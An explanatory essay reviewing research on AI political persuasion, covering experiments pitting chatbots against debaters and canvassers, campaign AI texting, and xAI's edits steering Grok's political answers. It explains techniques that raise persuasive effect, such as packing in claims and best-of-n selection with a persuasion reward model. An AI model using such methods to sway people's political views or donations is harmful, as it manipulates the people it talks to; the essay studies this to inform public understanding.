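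The advert experiments are the closest match to the usual chatbot experiment, because in both, people agreed to take part and gave their opinions immediately afterwards. The two Fox News results concern the same channel, but one averages over everyone in a town and the other covers only people who watched more, so their sizes are not directly comparable. Nickerson's result is on a different scale from the others.

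Comparing a chatbot's immediate effect on views of an unfamiliar policy with the 0.58 points for campaign contact does not show that AI is many times more persuasive than a person, because the two figures also differ in topic, timing and setting. The Ohio canvassers had an immediate effect of about 6 points too, which would have looked impressive without a follow-up. Only experiments that give people and AI the same task can separate the effect of who is persuading from these other differences.

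### What chatbots might do differently

Those who think AI strongly influences beliefs reply that most of these baselines come from one-way messages about famous candidates, whereas chatbots answer objections and people choose to consult them. They can cite *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026), which describes experiments in four countries in which chatbots in many cases moved opposition voters by 10 percentage points or more.

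AI's ability to answer back is probably the weaker half of this reply. Canvassers can answer back too, and they had almost no effect close to a general election. The evidence on AI is mixed. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found conversation more persuasive than a fixed message, but Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, describes research in which conversations and customised messages were no more persuasive than a single basic argument.

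The topic seems to matter more. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in *Science*, discusses election experiments by Lin and colleagues in which a chatbot promoting a well-known candidate persuaded only people who had initially opposed that candidate. The chatbot was least effective in the highly polarised United States, as Kalla and Broockman's explanation would predict. According to the commentary, AI is a very good persuader on the average political issue, but probably not a superhuman one.

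The point about choice is stronger, but it applies more to campaign chatbots than to general-purpose ones. A campaign that builds a chatbot still has to get voters to talk to it. Ethan Porter, a disinformation researcher at George Washington University, told The Spokesman-Review that this would be very hard outside experiments. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) likewise reports that traditional campaigning currently scales better. But people already open general-purpose chatbots for their own reasons. When they ask a question, they want the answer and are likely to read it, which nearly completes Zaller's first step. A chatbot that someone consults every day may therefore resemble a news channel more than an advert, and the Fox News studies suggest that a source people return to can shift votes in a way that a single advert does not.

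People can also avoid sources they disagree with, which limits how much those sources influence them. Simon and Altay note that many conspiracy theorists distrust Wikipedia because they see it as politically biased, and they expect the same to happen with language models. If so, people will pick a chatbot that suits them or dismiss answers they don't like.

But Simon and Altay also stress that mass persuasion works well when people trust the source. Nearly everyone believed the news that Queen Elizabeth II had died, and most people accept what scientists tell them about how continents formed. Simon and Altay think language models will probably gain more of this trust as they become more accurate and more widely used. A voter who would never let a chatbot tell her which party to support might still believe what it tells her about an obscure ballot measure, a new vaccine or a war she has just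 heard of.

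## The view that people do the influencing, with AI as their instrument

A voter who accepts a chatbot's account of an obscure ballot measure is also relying on the people who wrote its training text and the company that built it. Some researchers conclude that AI gives some people more influence over others, much as owning a printing press once did, rather than taking influence away from people. If so, AI could be extremely persuasive without humanity as a whole losing influence, though particular people might lose a great deal.

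### Language models as a cultural technology

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare language models with print, markets and bureaucracies rather than with intelligent beings. All of these let people use knowledge that others have gathered. When the price of flour rises, a baker can use less without knowing whether a drought or a war caused the increase, because the price condenses what thousands of farmers and shippers know. A language model condenses written culture, and its users can ask for that material in new forms. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the people who rated the model's answers. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) add that researchers with enough access to a model and its training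 text can trace an answer to individual documents and their authors.

People still experience a chatbot as somebody. Farrell and colleagues attribute this to an old habit. Storytellers have always passed on information through invented characters, and people readily treat markets and states as if they were agents.

The effects could still be large. Farrell and colleagues think print played an important part in the French Revolution, and they leave open whether language models will matter as much. They expect power to move towards people who can make full use of the technology, and away from those it is used on and those who supply its data.

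Their claim that language models are not agents, and will not become agents by growing larger, is open to doubt, since developers increasingly give these models long tasks to carry out on their own. But the argument about influence does not depend on this claim. A human canvasser is an agent with her own opinions, yet she is still a campaign's instrument for winning votes, because the campaign sets her task and can dismiss her.

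### Campaigns, governments and charities that use AI

In one experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children. The AI persuaded the donors, but people run the charity and decide how to spend the money.

In 2026, American campaigns tried using AI to persuade voters by text message. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes chatbots that campaigns supply with approved material and instructions for engaging voters. The chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters care about and, in some cases, try to change their minds. According to a Republican strategist in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), a person almost always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter replies.

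The companies selling these services make large claims. One chief executive told NPR that his product was "the greatest volunteer you've ever had". A partner at another firm, Vector Political, said that 5 to 10 per cent of people reply to its texts and that 10 to 20 per cent of those exchange ten or more texts, which works out to between 0.5 and 2 per cent of everyone who gets one. These figures come from a seller of the product, and they measure engagement rather than changed minds. He and others in the trade said that their clients prefer not to go public, which makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the texting won any votes.

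Spending on AI-generated political adverts rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to more than $187 million in 2026, according to a Wesleyan Media Project researcher in CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*. Over 90 per cent of the money supported Republicans, as NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports, and many of those candidates lost. In Michigan, the Republican Mike Rogers put out an advert showing his opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, inside a Trojan horse with other left-wing politicians, but El-Sayed won. Strategists thought many of the adverts were too absurd to work, and one Texan voter remembered thinking they were obviously fake but could not recall anything in them.

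However, lost elections are poor evidence of whether the adverts worked. The Democrats won by a landslide, as many polls had predicted, and nobody knows how the same candidates would have done without AI. Experiments find that ordinary political adverts have an effect of around a percentage point at most, and an effect of that size would not be visible in a landslide. The adverts do illustrate the instrument view well, since people picked the target and the message in every case.

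Foreign governments also have their own purposes, and they increasingly use AI in covert online campaigns. American intelligence agencies found that Russia, Iran and others had tried to influence the midterms, though the efforts appeared minimal. CNA cites the analysis firm Graphika, which found that three China-linked groups of accounts on X drew most of their attention from within their own circles. It also cites an OpenAI report on an Iran-linked operation that published about 100 articles under invented names, mostly about relations between the two countries rather than the elections. Some operations may still come to light, and others may aim to erode trust slowly, which election results would not show.

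AI may also shift influence inside governments. Senior Chinese officials have long struggled to find out what their subordinates are doing, because junior officials manipulate the statistics that decide their careers. AI-written reports might help senior officials, but Farrell and Shalizi point out that junior officials could have documents written to mislead the AI. Either group might therefore gain influence over the other.

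### How voters judge campaigns that use AI

Using AI may hurt campaigns. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to name a political or social issue that mattered to them. Each person then read about a campaign that disagreed with them and wanted to contact them. The researchers randomly varied whether the description mentioned a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and whether the stated aim was to inform or to persuade. Participants rated the proposed contact on scales from 1 to 7.

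| Rating | Effect of AI instead of a human (US / UK) | Effect of persuading instead of informing (US / UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | 0.02 / −0.03 (neither distinguishable from zero) | −0.18 (not distinguishable from zero) / −0.23 |
| Threat to one's freedom | 0.19 / 0.27 | 0.87 / 0.79 |
| Acceptability | −0.58 / −0.55 | −0.50 / −0.57 |
| Positive impact | −0.44 / −0.31 | −0.30 / −0.31 |
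| Intention to avoid campaigns in future | 0.38 / 0.50 | 0.42 / 0.56 |
| Negative view of the organisation | 0.55 / 0.48 | 0.38 / 0.40 |

People disliked being the target of persuasion, and separately disliked the use of AI, even to inform. They also thought worse of the organisation responsible, which fits the idea that they see the chatbot as somebody's instrument. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had expected the negative effect of combining AI with persuasion to exceed the sum of the separate effects, but found no sign of this. On several ratings in the UK, the combined effect was smaller than that sum.

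Yet AI made no detectable difference to whether people said they would take part. In the UK, people who usually avoid political conversations responded more favourably to AI, relative to a human, than other people did. A campaign that uses AI could therefore damage its reputation and still get people to talk to it. The participants only imagined the contact, though, and were told that it involved AI. North Dakota and California require campaigns to disclose this in their first message, but voters elsewhere may never find out, and then they couldn't hold it against the campaign.

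### Companies that supply the models

The company behind a chatbot can change the answers everyone gets, while a campaign that instructs the chatbot affects only the conversations the campaign starts. Companies often make these changes by editing the system prompt, the written instructions they attach to every conversation. In 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI repeatedly made such changes to Grok, its chatbot on the social network X.

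According to PolitiFact, users found in February 2025 that someone had altered Grok so that it would not name Musk when asked who spread misinformation. In May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa. In an explanation reprinted by IT-Online, xAI said that an unauthorised change on 14 May had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made the change had bypassed the company's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI promised to tighten its checks and publish Grok's system prompts.

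After Musk complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media", xAI officially instructed it in July to assume that subjective views from the media were biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Soon afterwards, Grok told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation (Fortune, 2025). When another user asked about the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it named misinformation and disinformation. Musk said he would fix that by morning, and the answer became low fertility rates, one of his preoccupations, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

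A single answer can mislead because a chatbot may reply differently each time, so the New York Times put questions from an ideology survey to successive versions of Grok. According to the result quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions by 11 July, mainly those about government and the economy. On about a third, mostly about social issues such as abortion, they had moved left. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right* notes that most of the changes came from short, inexpensive edits to the prompt.

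This is unusually direct evidence that a supplier can choose the political direction of its model's answers, although its control was imperfect, since some answers moved left. The Times measured what Grok wrote but did not measure whether anyone believed it. States can also influence what models say through their suppliers. Farrell and Shalizi mention that developers train Chinese models such as DeepSeek to avoid direct answers about the Tiananmen Square massacre, with patchy results so far.

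Newspapers have editorial policies on which claims need a second source and when to quote both sides. AI companies write similar rules for their models. OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave, including on contested political questions. If a rule requires a model to present both sides of open disputes, somebody still has to decide which disputes are open. Few people would object if the model gave two sides on the death penalty and one on whether vaccines cause autism, but it is much harder to decide how many to give on how immigration affects wages. The person who decides is making an editorial decision for every user who asks.

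Publishing the rules lets outsiders object to them. Journalists could quote Grok's July instructions, for example, because they were public. But nobody except the user reads most chatbot answers, whereas an editor can read an article before it is published. Published rules also leave out much of what a model learned in training, which may be why some of Grok's answers moved in the opposite direction from the one Musk wanted.

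### Small groups with little money

Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in a strongly Republican part of West Virginia, told CBS News he was "personally pretty against AI". He used AI texting anyway because he saw it as another way to make voters feel heard. Candidates like him rarely have enough volunteers to talk to everyone. If AI makes skilled advocacy cheap, people who couldn't afford it before could gain the most.

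The savings reported so far are moderate. The study that Hedrih describes put the cost of chatbot persuasion at $48 to $75 per voter, against $100 for traditional methods. A tenants' group with $6,000 could pay for 60 voters with traditional methods or 80 to 125 with a chatbot. A party with $6 million could pay for 60,000 or 80,000 to 125,000, still a thousand times as many. Lower prices alone therefore do not help the small group catch up. The gap would narrow if the group had mainly lacked staff or expertise, or if the party ran out of people willing to talk to a chatbot.

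The technology could also change who benefits. Farrell and Shalizi expect power to be less concentrated if small, cheap models can soon do much of what the biggest ones do, and more concentrated if the biggest keep a decisive lead. The 2026 adverts are not an encouraging precedent for outsiders, because much of the money backed candidates of one major party.

### Effects that nobody chose

A chatbot is hard to call an instrument when its answers lean in a direction that no user, campaign or developer chose, whatever their effect on readers. Grok may have come close to this in July 2025. In a statement quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), xAI said that when users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, the model would search for what xAI or Musk had said on the subject, to align itself with the company. xAI presented this as a fault, though outsiders have only its word that nobody intended it.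 The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) quotes a note in the prompt saying that this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that a fix to the model was on its way.

People who hold the instrument view can reply that markets and bureaucracies have no intentions either, yet constantly produce results nobody planned. Before 2008, central banks watched a few key variables and paid little attention to housing, where instabilities built up until they caused a financial crisis. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into broad grades so that buyers did not have to inspect every load. The owners of grain elevators, where the grain was stored, profited at the farmers' expense by blending good grain with poor until the mixture just qualified for a better grade. Farrell and Shalizi use the story to show that a crude summary can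 create winners and losers. On this account, the right response to an unplanned slant in a chatbot is to find out who gains from it and who could change it.

The reply is good, but it uses the word "instrument" too loosely. A drought also makes some farmers rich and ruins others, and nobody would call it a tool of the ones who got rich. To answer this objection, defenders of the view have to argue from responsibility instead of intention. Unlike a drought, an AI system is under the control of a company, which can rewrite its prompt or retrain its model. Once xAI knew that Grok was looking up Musk's opinions, leaving it that way would have been a choice, and the influence would have been xAI's.

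That works only if someone notices the lean and someone is able and willing to remove it. Grok's habit was conspicuous, and users complained. The Chicago farmers felt cheated, but they found it hard to organise against a system that looked technical and was difficult to explain. A language model can be even harder to explain, because even its developers often cannot tell what its internal patterns represent. Farrell and colleagues acknowledge that people had to work for a long time to create the institutions that restrained print and markets, such as editors, libel laws and deposit insurance. Until something comparable exists for AI, an unnoticed lean would go uncorrected, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

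## Whether AI persuades better than people in conversation

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the most thorough test of whether AI persuades better than people doing the same task. Their four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

### Debaters and canvassers against AI

In three of the experiments, participants rated one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, had a text conversation about it, and rated it again. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to an AI persuader, a human persuader, or a control conversation with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic. The median conversation with a persuader lasted six turns and 14 minutes. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, all told to argue by providing information, which had worked best in earlier research.

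The researchers sought out skilled persuaders to compete against AI. Their baseline was 132 random laypeople from Prolific, a website that pays study participants. Before the first experiment, they also held a three-week tournament among 1,154 Prolific users and invited roughly the top tenth to compete against AI. They recruited 56 elite debaters as well. All had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters voted on which proposals everyone in the study would argue, so they could choose ones that suited them. The researchers also hired 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

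| Human persuaders | Pay | Preparation | Their persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | £12 an hour, plus £10 for the top tenth | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | £24 an hour, plus about £8 per conversation | 4 days' notice, 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | £30 an hour, plus about £8.50 per conversation | 21 days' notice, 8 hours of paid research, about 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
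| Professional canvassers | £140 an hour | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The bonus depended on how close the persuader came to being as persuasive as AI, and anyone who matched AI would have earned £15 per conversation. In every group except the random laypeople, the four best persuaders also won prizes of £250 to £1,000.

The effects and leads in the table come from a single statistical model that pools all three experiments. In that model, AI's own effect is about 12.9 points and its lead over the debaters is 4.6 points. When the researchers compared the debaters only with AI conversations in the same experiment, AI still led, by 6.0 points. The 6.0 is arguably the cleaner figure, because people were randomly assigned to a debater or an AI within an experiment but were not randomly assigned to experiments.

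Some individuals could be much more persuasive than their group's average, but none of the 318 persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above AI's average of 13.9 points. The highest estimate was 9.9. Most persuaders held only between 8 and 25 conversations, so the researchers' method pulls each estimate towards the group's average, which could hide an exceptional persuader. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 appeared to beat AI by a statistically significant margin, but about 16 would have done so by chance even if everyone had been exactly as persuasive as AI.

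AI also led on all ten proposals, by between 3.0 and 9.6 points. Its advantage was largest among people who initially opposed the proposal. After talking to AI, 48 per cent of them supported it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the human groups.

AI's lead does not seem to come only from people trying to compete with it on facts. In 71 per cent of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying mainly on stories, the other person's values or careful listening, and AI's lead in these was still 6.0 points. Kalla and Broockman found that exchanging stories worked in doorstep conversations where arguments alone did not, but stories may need a voice and a face to work, or more patience than people have in a typed chat with a stranger.

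### Coaching the debaters and slowing down the AI

For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back to train for eight hours with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see how far each of their own earlier conversations had moved the other person. They could also look up what the AI would have written in their place at any point in those conversations.

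After coaching, the debaters wrote messages that were 19 per cent longer and contained more facts, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Within a single experiment, AI's lead fell from 6.0 points over the uncoached debaters to 4.1 over the coached ones. Since that drop is larger than the debaters' own improvement, part of it probably came from AI doing slightly worse the second time.

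Hackenburg and colleagues then limited the AI's speed and reply length instead. Debaters in the first experiment had written replies of 54 words on average and taken about 95 seconds over each. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared in less than a second. In a new condition, they made the AI wait about 92 seconds before each reply and aim for an average of 51 words.

Models follow instructions about length only loosely, so the researchers reset the target every day:

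*new target = (debaters' average − share of conversations done × AI's average so far) ÷ (1 − share of conversations done)*

For example, if half the conversations were done and the AI had averaged 57 words, the new target would be (51 − 0.5 × 57) ÷ 0.5 = 45 words. The AI's final average was 55 words.

When the AI was limited to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points (95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Full-speed AI beat the slowed version by 4.2 points.

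The match was not quite exact. People stayed for 6.4 turns with the slowed AI and 4.7 with the coached debaters, so the AI wrote about a quarter more per conversation. If the extra text helped the AI, a debater with the same number of turns might have been more persuasive than it was.

### The number of claims

Slowing the AI also cut the number of fact-checkable claims it made (such as "rail fares rose by 5 per cent last year") from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Hackenburg and colleagues think AI persuades better than people mainly because it fits more of these claims into a conversation, whether or not they are accurate.

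To test this, they compared the average number of claims with the average persuasive effect in 13 conditions, some with human persuaders and some with AI. A line through the 13 points, with claims on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in effect between conditions (R² = 0.89). On that line, each doubling of the number of claims adds the same amount to the predicted effect, so going from 5 claims to 10 would help as much as going from 20 to 40.

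The high R² comes from only 13 points, each an average over hundreds of conversations. Averaging removes most of the differences between individuals, so claim density would predict the outcome of any single conversation much less well. The conditions also differ in length and speed. An AI that writes 294 words in an instant gives the other person more to read and perhaps less opportunity to think of objections. The researchers assigned people at random to the slowed AI, which shows that slowing it made it less persuasive. But they changed its length, speed and claims at once, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

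Other results suggest that the claims explain the persuasion. People rated the slowed AI's arguments about 12 points weaker and felt they had learned about 12 points less, but felt only about 7 points less understood. When the researchers put the numbers of claims and words into the same statistical model, claims predicted persuasion better. When they left out the slowed AI and compared human and AI conversations with equal numbers of claims, they no longer found a clear difference in persuasion.

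The tie between the slowed AI and the coached debaters is harder to explain. Coaching added 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54 per cent increase, which implies that the debaters went from about three claims to between four and five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive. When the researchers included the slowed AI in their comparison at equal numbers of claims, people were 1.4 points more persuasive, a difference just short of statistical significance. So each claim from a good human debater may persuade more than one from an AI, and the AI may compensate by making more of them.

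*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* provides stronger evidence in one respect, because its researchers randomly assigned models one of eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Telling models to provide facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for "Be as persuasive as you can". With the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, this instruction raised the number of claims from under 10 to more than 25. Across the eight strategies, the number of claims correlated with persuasion at 0.76, but the interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99, so the true correlation could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly perfect.

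Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, used the same instruction word for word and found no overall benefit. It made Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 slightly more persuasive, but with GPT-4.1 the share of people persuaded fell from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points above the control group. Giving a lot of information seems to be one good way for an AI to persuade, and some models are better at it than others.

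### Donations to Save the Children

Hackenburg and colleagues' fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. After a conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, which had done best in the earlier experiments. It was instructed to explain what individual donations achieve.

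Compared with a control conversation, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence (interval 11.3 to 18.1) is very unlikely to be due to chance. AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave also gave more.

This matters because giving away money is harder than moving a slider. But the sum was tiny, and participants had only just received it, so it may have felt less like their own than money in the bank. The canvassers also had to type, while fundraisers usually talk to people on the street or the doorstep. The result is good evidence that AI's advantage extends to small online donations, but weak evidence about whether it could get someone to sign up to give £10 a month.

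### Size, training and personal information

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* tested 19 models on 76,977 people in the UK, across 707 political issues. It is the best evidence on what makes one AI more persuasive than another, but it included no human persuaders.

Larger models were more persuasive, but not by much. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used in pre-training added about 1.6 points. Post-training made more difference. Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers believe were the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had post-trained them differently. That gap is larger than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

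The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. Copying the style of 9,000 successful conversations did not help noticeably, but using a reward model did. This was a second AI trained on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change someone's mind. The persuader drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the system sent the one the reward model rated highest. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older version of GPT-4o. A group without much money could therefore build a strong persuader, and the big companies' safeguards would not apply to it.

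Personal information made the models surprisingly little more persuasive. The researchers gave some models the person's initial opinion and their reasons for it, and in some cases details such as age and party. This added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point. A model with a lot of information about housing policy appears to be more persuasive than one with information about a person's weak spots, though people who fear AI persuasion often imagine the latter.

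The best combination of model, instructions and training had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination tested.

### Why other studies found a smaller lead, or none

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined earlier comparisons of AI with people and found a difference in persuasiveness of 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically zero. An older review by Huang and Wang, covering 121 experiments with nearly 54,000 people, also found that AI and people were equally good at changing attitudes and behaviour, according to the summary in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*

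An average near zero can hide large differences in both directions. Hölbling and colleagues found that the model, the design of the conversation and the topic together accounted for about 82 per cent of the variation between studies. That percentage is uncertain because they had few studies, but individual experiments also suggest that these factors matter.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had people debate either GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes. GPT-4 was detectably more persuasive than people only when it received personal details about its opponent, such as age, education and political party. With those details, the odds that the opponent moved towards its side were 81 per cent higher than in debates between two people. That means GPT-4 was the more persuasive 64 per cent of the time when it and a person were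 not equally persuasive.

The original paper attributed GPT-4's persuasiveness to the personal details. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew part of that conclusion in *Author Correction* because of a calculation error. The difference between GPT-4 with and without the details was not statistically significant (P = 0.07). The corrected result is closer to the small effect of personal information reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*.

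Salvi and colleagues also told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, less than its human opponents wrote. This removed its usual advantage in quantity, so a near tie is consistent with Hackenburg and colleagues' results for a slowed AI. Participants also had to argue the side opposite their opponent's, which tends to harden opinions. In most conditions, they ended up further from their opponent's position than they started.

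*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders in a quiz. Quiz takers answered ten questions with two possible answers each, while a persuader argued for an assigned answer that was right half the time. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers picked the assigned answer. Quiz takers picked it 67.5 per cent of the time with Claude and 59.9 per cent of the time with a human persuader. Someone who ignored the persuader would pick it about half the time, so Claude shifted roughly 17 or 18 answers in every hundred and people shifted about ten.

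Claude's lead over human persuaders was larger when it argued for wrong answers (10.3 percentage points) than for right ones (3.5). The lead began at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each question, mainly because of the questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After people had been confident that Claude was wrong about something, they followed it 60.5 per cent of the time, down from 72.6 per cent. There was no such drop for human persuaders. AI may have done so well on policy partly because people discussing a subject like pensions usually can't tell when a persuader is wrong, whereas quiz takers who know some of the answers can.

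Liu and colleagues suspected that confidence made Claude more persuasive, because it used more words like "completely" and "totally" than people did, and using these words was associated with greater success. But the model DeepSeek v3 used such words even more and did no better overall than people, although that comparison relied on human persuaders from the earlier experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues then found that their AI persuaders used fewer of these words than people did and were still more persuasive. Confidence may help in a quiz, where the persuader is arguing for one of two answers, but it does not explain AI's advantage on policy.

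Other studies compare AI with material that people wrote or recorded in advance. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, showed 4,955 Americans messages by GPT-4 or by professional political consultants. GPT-4's ordinary messages were 2 to 3 points more persuasive on average, but nearly all of the advantage came from right-wing positions, such as support for deportations. The two were about equal on left-wing positions. The consultants may have written weak right-wing messages, in which case GPT-4's advantage is less general than the averages suggest.

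Chen and colleagues' 2026 benchmark compared conversations with AI models to campaign-style videos of 30 to 60 seconds. On whether undocumented immigrants should qualify for lower college fees, a human advocate's video raised the share of supporters by 13.5 percentage points, and conversations with four AI models raised it by 20.3. An earlier study by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, with an older model, had found no significant difference between AI and people. Better models could explain the change. But a seven-turn conversation in which the chatbot writes 614 words gets much more of someone's attention than a one-minute video, so AI's larger effect in the benchmark is not due to skill alone.

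The comparison with people is even less direct in the election experiments. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had AI argue for one of the two main candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. They found larger effects than video adverts usually have, but the figures for adverts came from other studies with different participants and settings.

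It also matters which outcome a study measures. In *This House Debates AI*, Llama 3.1 405B took part in 100 written debates against 20 experienced human debaters. It won 51.2 per cent of them and came sixth out of 21. But independent raters picked the winners, and the study didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind. These outcomes can differ, because a judge may mark a debater down for presenting too many facts, even when those facts would have persuaded an ordinary reader.

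The studies in which AI clearly wins mostly use recent models and don't limit the length of their replies. The studies that find a tie mostly use older models, short replies or single messages. Letting people respond probably also makes AI more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear gain from interaction, so its value may depend on how the AI uses the extra turns.

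### Whether equal speed is the fair comparison

AI does not seem to argue better than people when both reply at the same speed, which is the fair comparison for judging skill. Message for message, a well-prepared debater is about as good. Full speed is the right comparison for predicting what will happen when campaigns and charities can choose between people and AI, because nobody paying for a chatbot will make it wait 92 seconds. AI's speed could lead them to replace people with it even if it argues no better.

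Even at full speed, the contest gave people some unnecessary disadvantages. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and people could not type while they waited for a reply, so they had to compose every message on the spot. A real campaign volunteer can paste in a paragraph polished weeks earlier, and a debater with a file of prepared answers could have made many more claims. Nobody knows how much of its lead AI would keep if people could use prepared text.

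Speech might help human persuaders more than it helps AI. Listeners hear words at the pace of speech, so an AI could not deliver 294 words in an instant. If quantity is the source of AI's advantage, the advantage should shrink in a phone call. People may also gain from tone of voice, reputation or physical presence. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite recent research in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text and good listening on video calls did not increase persuasion, so rapport may matter less than people assume.

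### Strangers, volunteers and instructions

The human persuaders in these experiments were strangers to the people they talked to. Much real persuasion happens between friends, relatives or colleagues, or between a doctor and a patient, and someone who trusts her sister may not need to hear 37 claims to be persuaded by her. The experiments therefore do not show that AI persuades better than the people who influence us most.

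The participants were also paid volunteers, and outside a study many people would end the conversation after two messages. The effects in the table were measured right after the conversations, and the effects of both AI and people shrank a great deal over the following months.

Nobody told the participants whether their partner was an AI, and it is unclear how much this matters. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025) reports that people who knew or suspected AI was involved became more critical of the arguments. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, people who thought they were facing an AI agreed with their opponent more, but they may have guessed it was an AI because the arguments were good.

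People's beliefs about a particular AI's motives probably matter more. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 people talked to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short warning that the model was biased against their party reduced its persuasive effect by 28 per cent. That is a substantial reduction from one message, and politicians can repeat such warnings for years, but most of the effect remained.

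In all the experiments that found a clear lead for AI, someone had also told the AI what to argue for. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models told to argue a side with models that discussed the topic naturally. The instruction raised the chance that people took that side by a further 10.6 percentage points. Someone who only asks a chatbot to explain a policy will therefore probably change her mind less than the people in these experiments did.

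## Whether the measured changes are real, lasting and acted on

Most of the evidence that AI is more persuasive than people comes from comparing two ratings that each participant gave about 15 minutes apart. In the expert trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, each rating was the average of three answers on a 0–100 scale, which reduced the effect of any one careless answer. But even careful answers can be misleading. Someone who goes from 40 to 53 on a new rail policy may have changed her mind, or she may just be less sure than before, or be acknowledging her partner's argument but forget it within days.

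One check is to ask a related question, because someone whose view has really changed should usually answer that differently too. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had a chatbot discuss mildly immoral acts with 53 young adults in Hong Kong, such as a manager promoting a relative who does the job badly. The participants' ratings of how immoral the acts were moved in the direction the chatbot pushed. The punishment they thought the wrongdoer deserved also moved a little at first, but two weeks later it showed no overall difference from the control condition. Teng and colleagues reply that the chatbot targeted only immorality and that punishment is a separate kind of judgment, which may be right but still means the change was narrow.

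### Pleasing the researcher

After a chatbot has argued for a policy for fourteen minutes, participants who are asked about that policy again may report more agreement out of politeness. A control group that chats about an unrelated topic, such as houseplants, does not remove this problem, because its members don't know which answer the researchers want.

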